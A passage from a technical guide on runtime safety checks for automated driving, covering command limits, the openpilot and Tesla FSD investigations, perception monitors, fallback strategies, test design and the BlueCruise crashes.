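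The evidence also covers only the moment of the scan, so the car still needs the earlier assumptions about hidden road users.

### Limits on commands

Some checkers inspect only the command. They can cap the steering torque or braking force, or limit how quickly either may change. They are easy to verify because they don't use data about the road, and they protect people if the network suddenly outputs a command for full steering lock.

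openpilot relies on limits of this kind. The company comma.ai develops it as open-source software for a device that owners fix to their windscreen and connect to the car's control network. On its *Safety* page, comma.ai sets out two main requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately, by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react. For steering, the second requirement means that it takes 0.9 s of maximum steering to move the car 1 m sideways. That is equivalent to a steady sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s².

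*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, on the company's blog, adds that the driver must always pay attention. A camera monitors the driver to encourage this. Code on a separate interface board, the panda, enforces the driver's ability to take over. Developers may publish modified versions of openpilot, but comma.ai tells them not to weaken the driver monitoring or the checks for excessive commands. If they change the safety code, their version must still pass all the safety tests.

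Neither main requirement concerns the distance to an obstacle. A car that holds a steady 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle changes neither its path nor its speed, so it stays within limits on such changes until it hits the vehicle. comma.ai's *Limitations* page warns owners that stationary vehicles in the same lane can impair openpilot's cruise control, as can a vehicle ahead that moves aside and reveals one. It also warns that openpilot can brake only to a limited degree, which may not be enough when a situation calls for abrupt braking.

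Command limits can make a check on the surroundings less effective. Suppose the example car's braking were limited to 3.5 m/s² to protect the traffic behind from false alarms. From 30 m/s, it would need 144 m to stop on a dry road instead of 90 m. If a stopped car came into view at 80 m, the example car would hit it at 21 m/s instead of 11 m/s. A builder who adds an obstacle checker therefore has to let the checker's braking commands bypass the limit or calculate every safe distance with the lower braking rate.

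A system like openpilot relies on the driver to check the surroundings. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that a person takes a fraction of a second to respond at best, and can take tens of seconds in a complex situation that requires thought. The driver also faces the timing problem that Simplex is meant to solve. At 30 m/s on a dry road, the example car must start braking just over 82 m from a stopped car. A driver who waits until then to see whether the car will brake, and takes 1.5 s to step in, will hit the stopped car at about 23 m/s. To prevent the crash, the driver has to brake before there is any sign that the system has failed.

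### The openpilot investigation

On September 21, 2026, the US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26007, into openpilot and three generations of comma.ai's devices. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the evaluation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged during "multiple crashes". Its early review suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

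That wording leaves open whether the software failed to detect the vehicles or detected them and didn't brake enough, and NHTSA has not named a cause. *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the agency will examine the system's performance and the safeguards meant to ensure safe operation.

In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 with a comma.ai device hit an empty police car in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. The police car was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another crash. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, identifies the software as FrogPilot, a fork of comma.ai's software by other developers. NHTSA says that some of the other crashes may have involved forks too. A rule that forks must pass comma.ai's safety tests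 does not protect people if an owner installs a fork that doesn't pass, though nothing published so far shows that this happened here.

It may also be unclear which system was braking. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a report in the Chinese trade publication 汽车商业评论, points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car. In some models openpilot controls both steering and speed, while in others it only steers and the factory cruise control handles following and braking. Castillo's *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (2026) mentions, without verifying them, reports from Rivian owners that openpilot used the car's own radar to keep its distance. Investigators therefore have to establish which program was in control in each crash before they can judge that program. A builder can make this much easier by recording the software version, the active controller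 and every intervention by the checker.

Crashes of this kind have also happened with systems other than comma.ai's. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords with partial driving automation hit stationary vehicles on interstate highways. Ford's design also left the driver responsible for noticing hazards and automation failures.

### Robots that follow written instructions

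Vision-language-action models raise the same problem for robots. These networks take camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the red block", and output movements. A 2026 review by Or covers eleven lines of research on these models and related safety methods, and finds that none supplies a complete check between the model and the machine. As the review describes it, such a check would allow each proposed action, modify it, block it, start a fallback or ask a person. The review was written at STATE16, a company Or heads, but an academic survey from the same year also lists a unified safety architecture as an unsolved problem. That survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), divides the existing run-time defences into guardrails on decisions, monitors and physical fail-safes.

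The form of the output affects what a checker can do. Some models output the speed of the robot's hand, which a small program can compare directly with a limit. Others output the torque at each joint, so the program needs a model of the arm to work out where the hand will go.

Many models also plan a series of movements from one observation, because this makes the motion smoother. Suppose a model plans one second of movement at a time for an arm moving at 1 m/s, and a person reaches into its path 0.2 s after the plan begins. The arm will travel another 0.8 m before the model uses a new image. A checker that approved the whole plan at the start wouldn't react to the person either, so it has to compare each movement with fresh sensor data just before the arm carries it out.

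Some checkers are too slow to prevent a collision. Li and colleagues warn that a correct decision can become useless if a defence adds too much delay. A second large model might recognise a dangerous instruction before the robot starts to move. But the fastest general-purpose model that drove a real Toyota in the tests described earlier took almost five seconds per command, far too long to decide whether to brake. A builder could use a large model to vet the instruction and a small program with its own sensor to prevent collisions.

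### How independent the checker really is

The case for a second component usually rests on multiplying the two miss rates, which is valid only if the misses are unrelated. If the network and the checker each miss one stopped car in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same car only once in a million. If one in ten of each component's misses has a cause that affects both, they will miss the same car about once in 10,000, and halving the checker's unrelated misses would barely change that. With one in a hundred, the figure is about once in 91,000. Reliability engineers call these common-cause failures, and even a small share of them can matter more than how good either component is.

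A team can measure how often the checker and the network miss the same obstacles by collecting recordings in which the network missed one and running the checker on them. If the checker also misses 10 out of 100 of these obstacles, its miss rate on the network's failures is 10%, however well it performs in ordinary traffic. This takes far fewer recordings than waiting for both to fail together on the road, but it covers only the kinds of failure the team has already found.

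Sensors are the most obvious thing the network and the checker might share. If both use the same camera, low sun or mud on the lens can blind them both. A lidar avoids glare because it supplies its own light, but thick fog affects both it and the camera. Certified control still depends on correct lidar readings, since a signature proves where a reading came from, not that it is right. Two sensors may also share a power supply, a clock or a calibration file. If the file gives the wrong mounting angle for both, they may indicate the same wrong lane.

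Two networks can make the same mistake even when they run on separate hardware. In 2019, some cars running openpilot drifted out of clearly marked lanes in bright sunshine. comma.ai traced the fault to its training data, in which the labelling software had marked sunlight reflecting off the car's bonnet as a lane line. A second network trained on those labels would probably have learned the same error, even with a completely different design. Chow and colleagues also caution that a second implementation gives less confidence than people often assume. A hand-written geometric algorithm is appealing largely because it has no training data, but the same engineers may choose its thresholds from the same recordings.

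Or describes how several checks can fail together because they all accept the same input. For example, a warehouse robot's out-of-date map shows an aisle as clear, and none of the robot's three software layers has independent evidence about the aisle. The model proposes a shortcut through the aisle. A guardrail on the instruction approves it because moving to a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it also treats the map as correct.

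Assumptions about braking are easy to overlook because they don't look like data. Suppose the example car's planner and checker both read its braking capability, 6 m/s², from the same settings file. On a wet road at 20 m/s, the checker detects a stopped car perfectly and takes over at 40 m, as it would on a dry road. Because the car brakes less well on the wet road, it hits the stopped car at 14 m/s. The checker therefore needs its own estimate of braking capability. Both controllers would still use the same brakes, so independent perception can't protect against brake failure.

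## Detecting degraded perception and choosing a fallback

Many figures in these calculations, such as braking capability, may be accurate when an engineer measures them and wrong an hour later. The car therefore has to detect when a figure is no longer accurate. It also needs a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a driver, for when it can no longer show that normal driving is safe.

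### Listing the assumptions

For each term in the constraint, the builder can list what its value depends on. Each dependency needs a signal the car can measure while driving.

| Assumption | Example car's value | Signal that it may have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection range for stopped cars | 80 m by day, 50 m at night | The car first detects signs and other vehicles closer than usual |
| Range error | At most 5 m | A fixed object seems to approach faster or slower than the wheel speed implies |
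| Missed detections | Few enough to confirm an obstacle in five frames | Tracks of visible objects break off |
| Reaction time | 0.5 s | Late timestamps, or brake pressure that builds up slowly in ordinary stops |
| Braking capability | 6 m/s² dry, 3 m/s² wet | Wheel slip, running wipers, or less deceleration than the brake pressure should produce |
| Hardest braking by the car in front | 8 m/s² | None until that car brakes |

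Nothing gives early warning that the last assumption is failing, so only a margin can cover it. When others fail, the car needs a new calculation rather than a fallback. For example, if the reaction time rises to 0.7 s, the highest safe speed on a dry day falls from 28.1 to 27.1 m/s, so the car can slow down a little and carry on. The car needs a fallback when it can no longer determine which value to use, or can't meet the constraint with the new one.

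Assumptions can also fail together. If heavy rain halves the detection range to 40 m and wets the road, the safe speed falls to 14 m/s. Software that accounted only for the shorter range would permit 19 m/s, and from that speed the car needs 70 m to stop on the wet road.

### What perception monitors catch and miss

While a car is driving, a perception monitor checks whether the car can still rely on its detector. The simplest monitors check the sensor itself. Almost everything in the camera image should change as the car moves, so software can flag an unchanging patch as dirt or ice on the lens. It can also measure blur and count the pixels that glare has turned white.

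These blockage checks are fast, but a builder can easily set their thresholds too high. At 80 m, a stopped car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high fills about 0.06% of an image that spans 60° by 40°. A spot of mud that size could hide the stopped car until the example car came closer, and a check that triggers only when dirt covers 10% of the image would miss the mud. Fog is also difficult for these checks because it leaves the lens clean and the image moving, and mainly removes contrast from distant objects.

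A second sensor allows a stronger test. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) compare the objects found by a camera network with those found by a lidar network, but only inside a zone around the car calculated from its speed, steering angle, size and braking. This limit avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect. For the example car on a dry road, such a zone would have to reach 43 m ahead at 20 m/s and 79 m ahead at 28 m/s. If the two lists of objects differ by more than an experimentally set threshold, the car starts a fallback.

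A disagreement doesn't reveal which sensor is wrong, so the cautious response is to treat an object on either list as real. The comparison also misses any object that both networks miss. Aslam and colleagues evaluated their monitor qualitatively on a model car in a laboratory, so their results can't show how many failures it would catch on a road. The example car has only a camera, so it would need another sensor to use this test.

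Software can still check a single camera against its own recent output. A parked lorry should get closer at the car's measured wheel speed, and it shouldn't vanish unless something has moved in front of it. If the detector overestimates every distance by 10%, the lorry will seem to approach at 30.8 m/s when the car is travelling at 28 m/s. But if the detector adds a constant 15 m to every distance, the speed of approach is correct, so the check misses the error. It also can't find an object that the detector has never reported.

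Tests for unfamiliar input compare the current image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data. They can flag snow for a network trained on summer roads, even when the detector's confidence score is high. Yun and Azizan's filter used scores of this kind to widen its margin. An unfamiliar image isn't always dangerous. A new advertisement on the back of a bus might raise the score as much as fog does. The tests may also give no warning when the detector misses a dark car at dusk, because the image can still resemble the training data.

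Most of these monitors have difficulty with fog on an empty road, because the detector finds nothing beyond 40 m, just as it would in clear air. The car can get some evidence from objects whose positions are already known. If the detector normally finds a mapped road sign at 80 m but today finds it only at 45 m, its range has probably fallen. Signs reflect light well, so the range for a dark stopped car may be even shorter.

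### The last moment at which a warning helps

A correct alarm can still come too late for braking to prevent a crash. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) measured how many alarms come early enough. They divided the deceleration a vehicle needs to avoid a collision by the maximum its brakes can deliver. Once this ratio exceeds 1, braking alone can't prevent the collision. The last-feasible-brake deadline is the last control step before the ratio exceeds 1.

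The table gives the ratio for the example car at 20 m/s, allowing for the 5 m it travels while its brakes build up force.

| Distance to a stopped car | Ratio on a dry road | Ratio on a wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 60 m | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| 40 m | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| 35 m | 1.11 | 2.22 |

On the dry road, the deadline is 38 m from the stopped car. An alarm at 45 m leaves an automatic system 0.3 s to spare, but a driver who takes 1.5 s to respond would need the alarm at 68 m.

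Chahine and colleagues compared two alarm channels on a simulated one-tenth-scale car driving at about 3 m/s through crossing traffic. They counted an alarm as useful if it came at least 0.1 s before the deadline. The geometric channel combined 15 detectors. Twelve predicted how close the car would come to other vehicles if everything kept its current speed and direction. The other three used how fast that clearance was shrinking, the time to collision and the required deceleration.

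The dual stress channel used the car's own controller. Every 50 ms, the controller planned the next 1.1 s by solving an optimisation problem with a barrier constraint for each obstacle. Each constraint's multiplier in the solution measures how much the plan's objective value would fall if that constraint were slightly looser. Dual stress is a weighted sum of these multipliers, so it rises when the constraints restrict the plan more. For a car that only brakes, the multiplier is the difference between the acceleration the controller would choose without the constraint and the highest safe acceleration. In the earlier filter example, the learned controller braked at 2 m/s² when the filter required 4.5, so the multiplier is 2.5.

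The team used 500 scenarios to set the thresholds, allowing each channel at most 10% false alarms, and then ran 2,000 new scenarios. In 309 of these, the car had a collision that braking could have prevented.

| Channels that gave a useful alarm | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 128 |
| Dual stress only | 85 |
| Geometric only | 18 |
| Neither | 78 |

Dual stress gave a useful warning of 69% of the collisions, and the geometric channel 47%. Together they covered 75%, but the team didn't tune the pair to a common false-alarm limit, so the combined figure may come with more false alarms. An alarm also sounded in all of the other 78 collisions, but typically 0.05 s after the deadline.

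The team then reran the 85 cases that only dual stress had caught, with the car braking fully from the moment the alarm sounded. The car avoided 82 of the collisions. The team hasn't yet compared this with braking at moments when no alarm sounded, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit depends on the alarm's timing.

Dual stress has an advantage at close range because it reflects whether the car has a way out. In each of six pairs of simulated cut-ins, another car made the same movement, once with the neighbouring lane open and once with it blocked. The stress stayed at zero when the lane was open and set off the alarm when it was blocked. However, the signal needs about a second of observation. At a junction with an obstructed view, it gave no early warning of cars crossing faster than about 2 m/s, while the geometric channel gave about 4 s of warning.

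Late data did far more harm in these tests than occasional missing data. Delaying every measurement by 0.1 s raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 969, whereas dropping 5% of measurements raised it only to 334. When the delay was combined with noise and dropped measurements, the order of the two channels reversed, with the geometric channel giving the only useful alarm in 308 collisions and dual stress in 181. These results are a good reason to keep both channels and monitor timestamps closely.

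Both channels calculate danger from obstacle positions the car already has. The study involved no real perception, and neither alarm would sound for a stopped car that the detector had missed. The channels can complement a perception monitor but can't replace one.

### Late warnings in the Tesla investigation

NHTSA is investigating late and missing warnings in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires constant driver supervision. The agency opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect that glare or airborne particles had impaired its cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred".

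Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check for consistency over time might catch the loss of a tracked vehicle, but not a vehicle that was never detected.

Tesla introduced its software for detecting degraded visibility when it began to abandon radar in 2021. It started work on an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA adds that such crashes may have been under-reported because of gaps in Tesla's data and labelling.

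On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026), this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The agency is also concerned about the updated software, and it is examining six more incidents that may be related.

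NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks for measurements that anyone building a perception monitor should have. These include the time FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage, and its detection range in fog, smoke and glare. The agency also asks why Tesla changed a visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether changes meant to reduce needless braking made the system miss more real cases.

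Much of what Tesla has told NHTSA is confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covers marked parts of its first response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. Tesla has said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare. Even if the technique works as described, it would do little for fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

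Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek that ordinary radar worsens the signal and that cameras alone are safer, but conceded that adding high-resolution radar would be better still. NHTSA has asked for the background to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that Tesla knew of a safety gap, but this is a guess because the document's contents aren't public.

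NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 requests. No outcome was public by early December. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean a decision by about September 2027.

### When visibility halves

A warning about visibility must come earlier than a warning about an obstacle, because the car must slow down before an obstacle can appear at the shorter range. Suppose the example car is going 28 m/s on a dry road when fog cuts its detection range from 80 to 40 m over 5 s. The safe-speed formula gives 19.1 m/s for a range of 40 m. Slowing to that speed at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 4.5 s.

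| When the car starts slowing | Speed when the range reaches 40 m | Stopping distance | Impact if a stopped car then appears at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as the range begins to fall | 19 m/s | 40 m | none |
| 2 s later | 22 m/s | 51 m | 12 m/s |
| When the range reaches 40 m | 28 m/s | 79 m | 22 m/s |

In the last case, the monitor may have measured the 40 m correctly, but the car is still 9 m/s too fast.

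The first case requires a monitor that responds immediately, because at 28 m/s the car has less than 1 m of range to spare. If the monitor takes 1 s to confirm that visibility is falling, the range shrinks by 8 m in that time. The car has to keep those 8 m in reserve while the air is still clear, which lowers its normal speed to 26.5 m/s.

If the range fell by 40 m in one second, the car would have to brake at more than 7 m/s² to stay within its limit, which it can't do even on a dry road. Low sun after a bend can blind a camera that quickly. Software can predict the sun's position from a clock and a map, and slow the car before the bend. Mud thrown up by a lorry is harder to predict, so the car would need a second sensor or a longer gap behind lorries.

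### Choosing a fallback

| Fallback | What it requires | From 28 m/s | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed | A known remaining detection range | 4.5 s to reach 19 m/s | Faster traffic behind |
| Longer gap | A vehicle ahead that the car can still track | 10 s to gain 20 m by driving 2 m/s slower | A stationary obstacle that the detector misses |
| Handover | An alert driver who can see the road | 280 m during a 10 s handover | The driver responds late or not at all |
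| Stop in lane | Working brakes and enough steering to stay in lane | 14 s and 196 m at 2 m/s² | A collision from behind |
| Stop at the roadside | A free shoulder and a clear view to the side and rear | Depends on the nearest shoulder | A lane change with impaired perception |

Slowing is usually the best first step because it leaves more time for any other response. A longer gap helps when the car has trouble measuring the vehicle ahead, for example in spray. Neither is enough if the camera fails completely. At 28 m/s, the last good image showed at most 80 m of clear road and the car needs 79 m to stop, so it has to brake hard at once. A gentler stop at 2 m/s² would take it 116 m past the end of the road it had last seen to be clear. Aslam and colleagues argue that automated vehicles must be able to keep operating after a failure, because at motorway speeds they may have no safe state they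 can switch to immediately. The example car would therefore need a second sensor good enough for driving slowly to a safe place.

Handover to the driver is often the cheapest option for the developer, but the car must remain safe until the driver takes control. It should slow down while it waits and have another fallback ready if the driver doesn't respond. The conditions that degrade the car's perception may also affect the driver's. In a 2016 Tesla crash that Aslam and colleagues describe, neither the driver nor Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system recognised the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. A vehicle designed to operate without a driver can't use handover.

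A fallback should also avoid bold manoeuvres when the car has poor information. In a merge simulated by Chahine and colleagues, the car could safely give way when the alarm sounded, although giving way didn't increase its clearance. When the car accelerated instead, it ran off the road.

### Why stopping can create danger

On a motorway, the fog that makes the example car stop also hides it from the traffic behind. A driver following at 28 m/s who sees the stopped car at 40 m and takes 1.5 s to react would travel 42 m before braking, and so would hit it at full speed. If the example car instead continued at 19 m/s, the same driver could slow to its speed using only about 20 m of the 40 m gap.

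*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes in which a Tesla was stationary in a live freeway lane. On October 6, 2025, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9:25 pm. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. On October 31, just after 3 am, another Model 3 stopped on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. For both crashes, Tesla's reports to the regulator listed a driver-assistance system as verified engaged and the car's speed as 0 mph.

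Tesla redacted the narrative, the software version and the operating-area field in both reports as confidential business information. The public therefore can't tell whether the software stopped the cars as a fallback, braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped for another reason. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, raise the same concern about redacted records in other cases. These crashes show how dangerous a stationary car can be, but not how often fallbacks cause such stops. A builder should record the reason for every automatic stop in a form investigators can read.

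Slowing unexpectedly seems less dangerous, though the evidence is limited. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Those cars mostly had human drivers who could press the accelerator, while an empty robotaxi has no one to do so.

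The car should still stop in its lane when moving would be worse, for instance if it has lost all view of the road. If it can still drive slowly, it should usually continue with its hazard lights on until it reaches a shoulder or an exit.

### Returning to normal driving

Fog seldom clears evenly, so the car's estimated range may waver between 48 and 52 m. If the car slowed whenever the estimate fell below 50 m and sped up whenever it rose above, it could switch back and forth every few seconds, and the drivers behind would have to respond to repeated braking for no visible reason. Designers can prevent this with separate thresholds and a waiting time. The car might slow as soon as the estimate drops below 50 m, but speed up only after it has stayed above 60 m for 10 s. The delay applies only to speeding up, because driving slowly for a few extra seconds does little harm.

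The car needs positive evidence that perception has recovered, such as detecting signs and other vehicles at the distance its normal speed requires. The end of an alarm isn't enough, because a monitor that compares detected objects may stop raising alarms on an empty road, where it has nothing to compare.

Strong evidence takes a long time to collect. The car would need 29 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of such objects at 80 m. With one suitable object every 100 m, this takes about two and a half minutes at 19 m/s. Showing a 99% detection rate would take 299 successes in a row, or 26 minutes, by which time the weather may have changed again. The car therefore has to rely mainly on tests before release, which must establish how well the detector works when the monitor's signals are normal. Checks on the road can then confirm that the signals are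 normal.

The car can also recover in stages. Once it has repeatedly detected objects at 60 m, it can drive at up to 24 m/s on a dry road while it gathers evidence for 80 m. Recovery should also depend on what caused the fallback. A dirty lens may be fine after cleaning, but a camera that cuts out three times in an hour will probably do so again, so the car should keep to a reduced speed until a technician examines the camera.

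A car that has stopped in a lane shouldn't wait for its perception to recover fully, because it is exposed to traffic from behind while it waits. If it can rely on a clear view of 10 m, the safe-speed formula allows about 8 m/s on a dry road, which is enough to reach a nearby shoulder.

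## Testing the constraint and judging the evidence

A fallback, margin, filter or checker that works in theory may still fail in a car. Testing them all on public roads would be slow and would put other people at risk. Builders therefore start with cheap tests that cover millions of situations, then move to expensive ones that cover far fewer but use the real vehicle.

### A test sequence

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
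|---|---|---|
| Checking the formula | Whether the constraint prevents a collision if its assumptions hold | Whether they hold |
| Replaying recorded drives | How early the detector finds real obstacles | What would have happened if the car had acted differently |
| Closed-loop simulation | How the detector, controller and filter affect one another when several things go wrong | Failures that the simulator's designers left out |
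| Track tests | How the real brakes, tyres and delays behave | How often rare failures occur |
| Monitoring in service | Situations that nobody thought to test | Any problem before the public meets it |

To check the formula, an engineer can run the constraint's code on random combinations of speed, gap, grip and slope, and compare each answer with a step-by-step calculation of the stop. This catches wrong units and missing terms. It can also expose cases the formula itself doesn't cover, such as the one Koopman and colleagues found in RSS, where the rear car has the better brakes. The engineer should also find out how close each assumption is to failing. The example car's detection range, for instance, has less than 1 m to spare at 28 m/s.

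In a replay, the team feeds recorded sensor data through the current software. This shows how far away each obstacle is when the detector finds it and how many frames the detector takes to confirm it. It also shows how often the constraint would have braked during ordinary human driving, which gives an early estimate of needless braking.

A recording stays valid only until the software's command differs from what the driver did. Suppose the driver braked at 2 m/s² and the new software would have braked at 6 m/s². The car would have been 2 m further back than in the recording after one second and 8 m after two, so the remaining images don't show what its camera would have seen.

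### Testing the detector and controller together

In a closed-loop test, the controller's commands move a real or simulated car, and that movement determines what the sensor captures next. Some failures appear only with this feedback. Suppose the example car's camera sits 1.3 m above the ground, and the software estimates distance from the point where an obstacle meets the road in the image. Hard braking tips the nose down by half a degree. Unless the software corrects for this, a stopped car 40 m away will seem to be 55 m away. The filter may then ease the brakes. As the nose rises, the estimated distance drops again, and the car has to brake again with less road left. A replay of a drive without hard braking can't reveal this failure, because the nose never dips.

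Earlier examples are Huang and colleagues' retrained model, which drifted out of its lane only when it was driven on the road, and Scarbro and colleagues' error bounds, which were no longer guaranteed to hold once the robot was moving.

Simulation also allows fault injection, in which a team deliberately delays data, deletes detections or reduces grip. The table gives the stopping-distance formula's result for the example car travelling at 28 m/s on a dry road when a stopped car comes into view 80 m ahead.

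| Injected fault | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops with less than 1 m to spare |
| Extra delay of 0.1 s | Hits at 5 m/s |
| Detector misses the first ten frames | Hits at 10 m/s |
| Braking capability of 5 m/s² instead of 6 | Hits at 11 m/s |
| All three | Hits at 16 m/s |

The car would have to drive at no more than 24 m/s to stop in time with all three faults. Teams should inject faults in combination because several assumptions can fail at once, as in the earlier example of heavy rain.

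Injected misses should also span consecutive frames, as real ones do. Deleting one frame in ten at random would delay the example car's tracker by only a few frames on average, but deleting the same number in one block could hide the obstacle until it is too late to brake.

Simulated images may be easier or harder for the network than real ones. The team can check by running the same approaches to a stopped car in the simulator and on a track. If the network detects the car at 85 m on average in the simulator but at 76 m on the track, the simulator overstates detection distance by 9 m. The team then shouldn't count a simulated stop with only 5 m to spare as a pass.

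On the track, the team can drive the test vehicle towards an inflatable car when the vehicle has worn tyres or a full load, or when the surface is wet. These runs measure the reaction time and braking capability directly. They are too few to show that failures are rare, since a system that fails one time in four still has about a 6% chance of passing ten runs in a row.

After release, the cars should log the distance at which they first detect each obstacle, every intervention by the filter and every fallback. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they can reveal a wrong assumption sooner. If the constraint assumes a detection range of 80 m and the logs contain several stopped cars first detected at 55 m, the team can lower the speed limit for those conditions before anyone is hurt. It helps to decide in advance how many such cases will trigger the change.

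### What counts as a failure

A team that counts only collisions will miss most of the useful evidence. The example car breaches its safety envelope whenever it needs more distance than it has, even if no harm follows. In the earlier example, with both cars travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car needed a gap of 42 m. If it follows at 30 m and the front car never brakes, it avoids a collision only by luck. When another driver cuts in and causes the breach, the team should instead record how long the car took to restore the gap.

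An intervention can also come too late without causing a crash. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the example car has to send its braking command 38 m before an obstacle. If it sends the command at 36 m and stops in time because the road has more grip than usual, the team should still record a late intervention.

Needless braking requires a different denominator because no obstacle is involved. The team might count decelerations above 3 m/s² for which a reviewer later finds no reason, and report them per 1,000 km. It must measure this rate and the miss rate with the same software and thresholds, because adjusting a threshold can improve one while worsening the other.

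Takeovers by a safety driver are harder to classify, because counting them all as successes hides failures and counting them all as failures penalises a cautious driver. The team can simulate what the car would have done without the takeover, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. The team should write down its definitions before the test, because it is easy to explain away a failure afterwards.

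### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the car fails in a fraction p of its encounters with stopped cars. The probability that it passes n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For small p, that gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The earlier figure of 299 encounters for a 99% detection rate comes from the same calculation. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 clean encounters, and to claim one in a million, 3 million. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so the team would then need some 47,000 encounters to support 1 in 10,000.

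Only relevant encounters count. If the example car comes across a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 1,000 km, it must drive 30 million km to collect 30,000 encounters. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 100,000 km a year, would take three years. Passing the same broken-down lorry 50 times adds little evidence. A software update can also invalidate the count, unless the team can show that the change doesn't affect detection or braking.

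A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters quickly, but the resulting bound applies only to the failure rate in that simulator. Likewise, a bound from tests on a track with one kind of target applies only to that track and that kind of target.

A team can reduce the work by testing each condition in proportion to how common it is. If wet nights account for 2% of encounters, 600 wet-night encounters without a failure put an upper bound of about 1 in 200 on the failure rate in that condition, and about 1 in 10,000 on its contribution to the overall rate. The team should publish the rate for each condition as well as the average.

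### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's partial-automation system, steers and controls the car's speed. On certain mapped highways, drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. Both happened at night, and each involved a 2022 Mustang Mach-E. Neither the driver nor the system braked in either crash, and three people died in total.

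On March 3, 2024, a disabled Toyota Prius stood in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford approached at about 71 mph (31.7 m/s) through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The table lists the Ford's log entries alongside the distances to the Elantra.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 s | At least 160 m (524 ft) | The road's geometry would first allow a view of the Elantra |
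| 3.1 s | 100 m (327 ft) | The example car would need this distance to stop on a dry road |
| 2.0 s | 64 m (209 ft) | The Ford's log begins, with a moving car ahead and to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | The log lists no vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 s | 15 m (49 ft) | The system first registers a stationary vehicle |
| Under 0.2 s | Under 8 m | The system requests a collision warning |

When the system registered the stationary Elantra, it gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking required a 5. The camera had detected no threat, so NTSB investigators think the signal came from radar alone, which is prone to false alarms from fixed objects such as bridges. Yet an image the camera stored one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 ft ahead.

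Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it didn't respond to vehicles its sensors had never detected moving, because mistaking a sign or bridge for a car could cause sudden braking. Even a confident detection therefore wouldn't have made the cruise control slow down, and emergency braking was the only automatic protection left.

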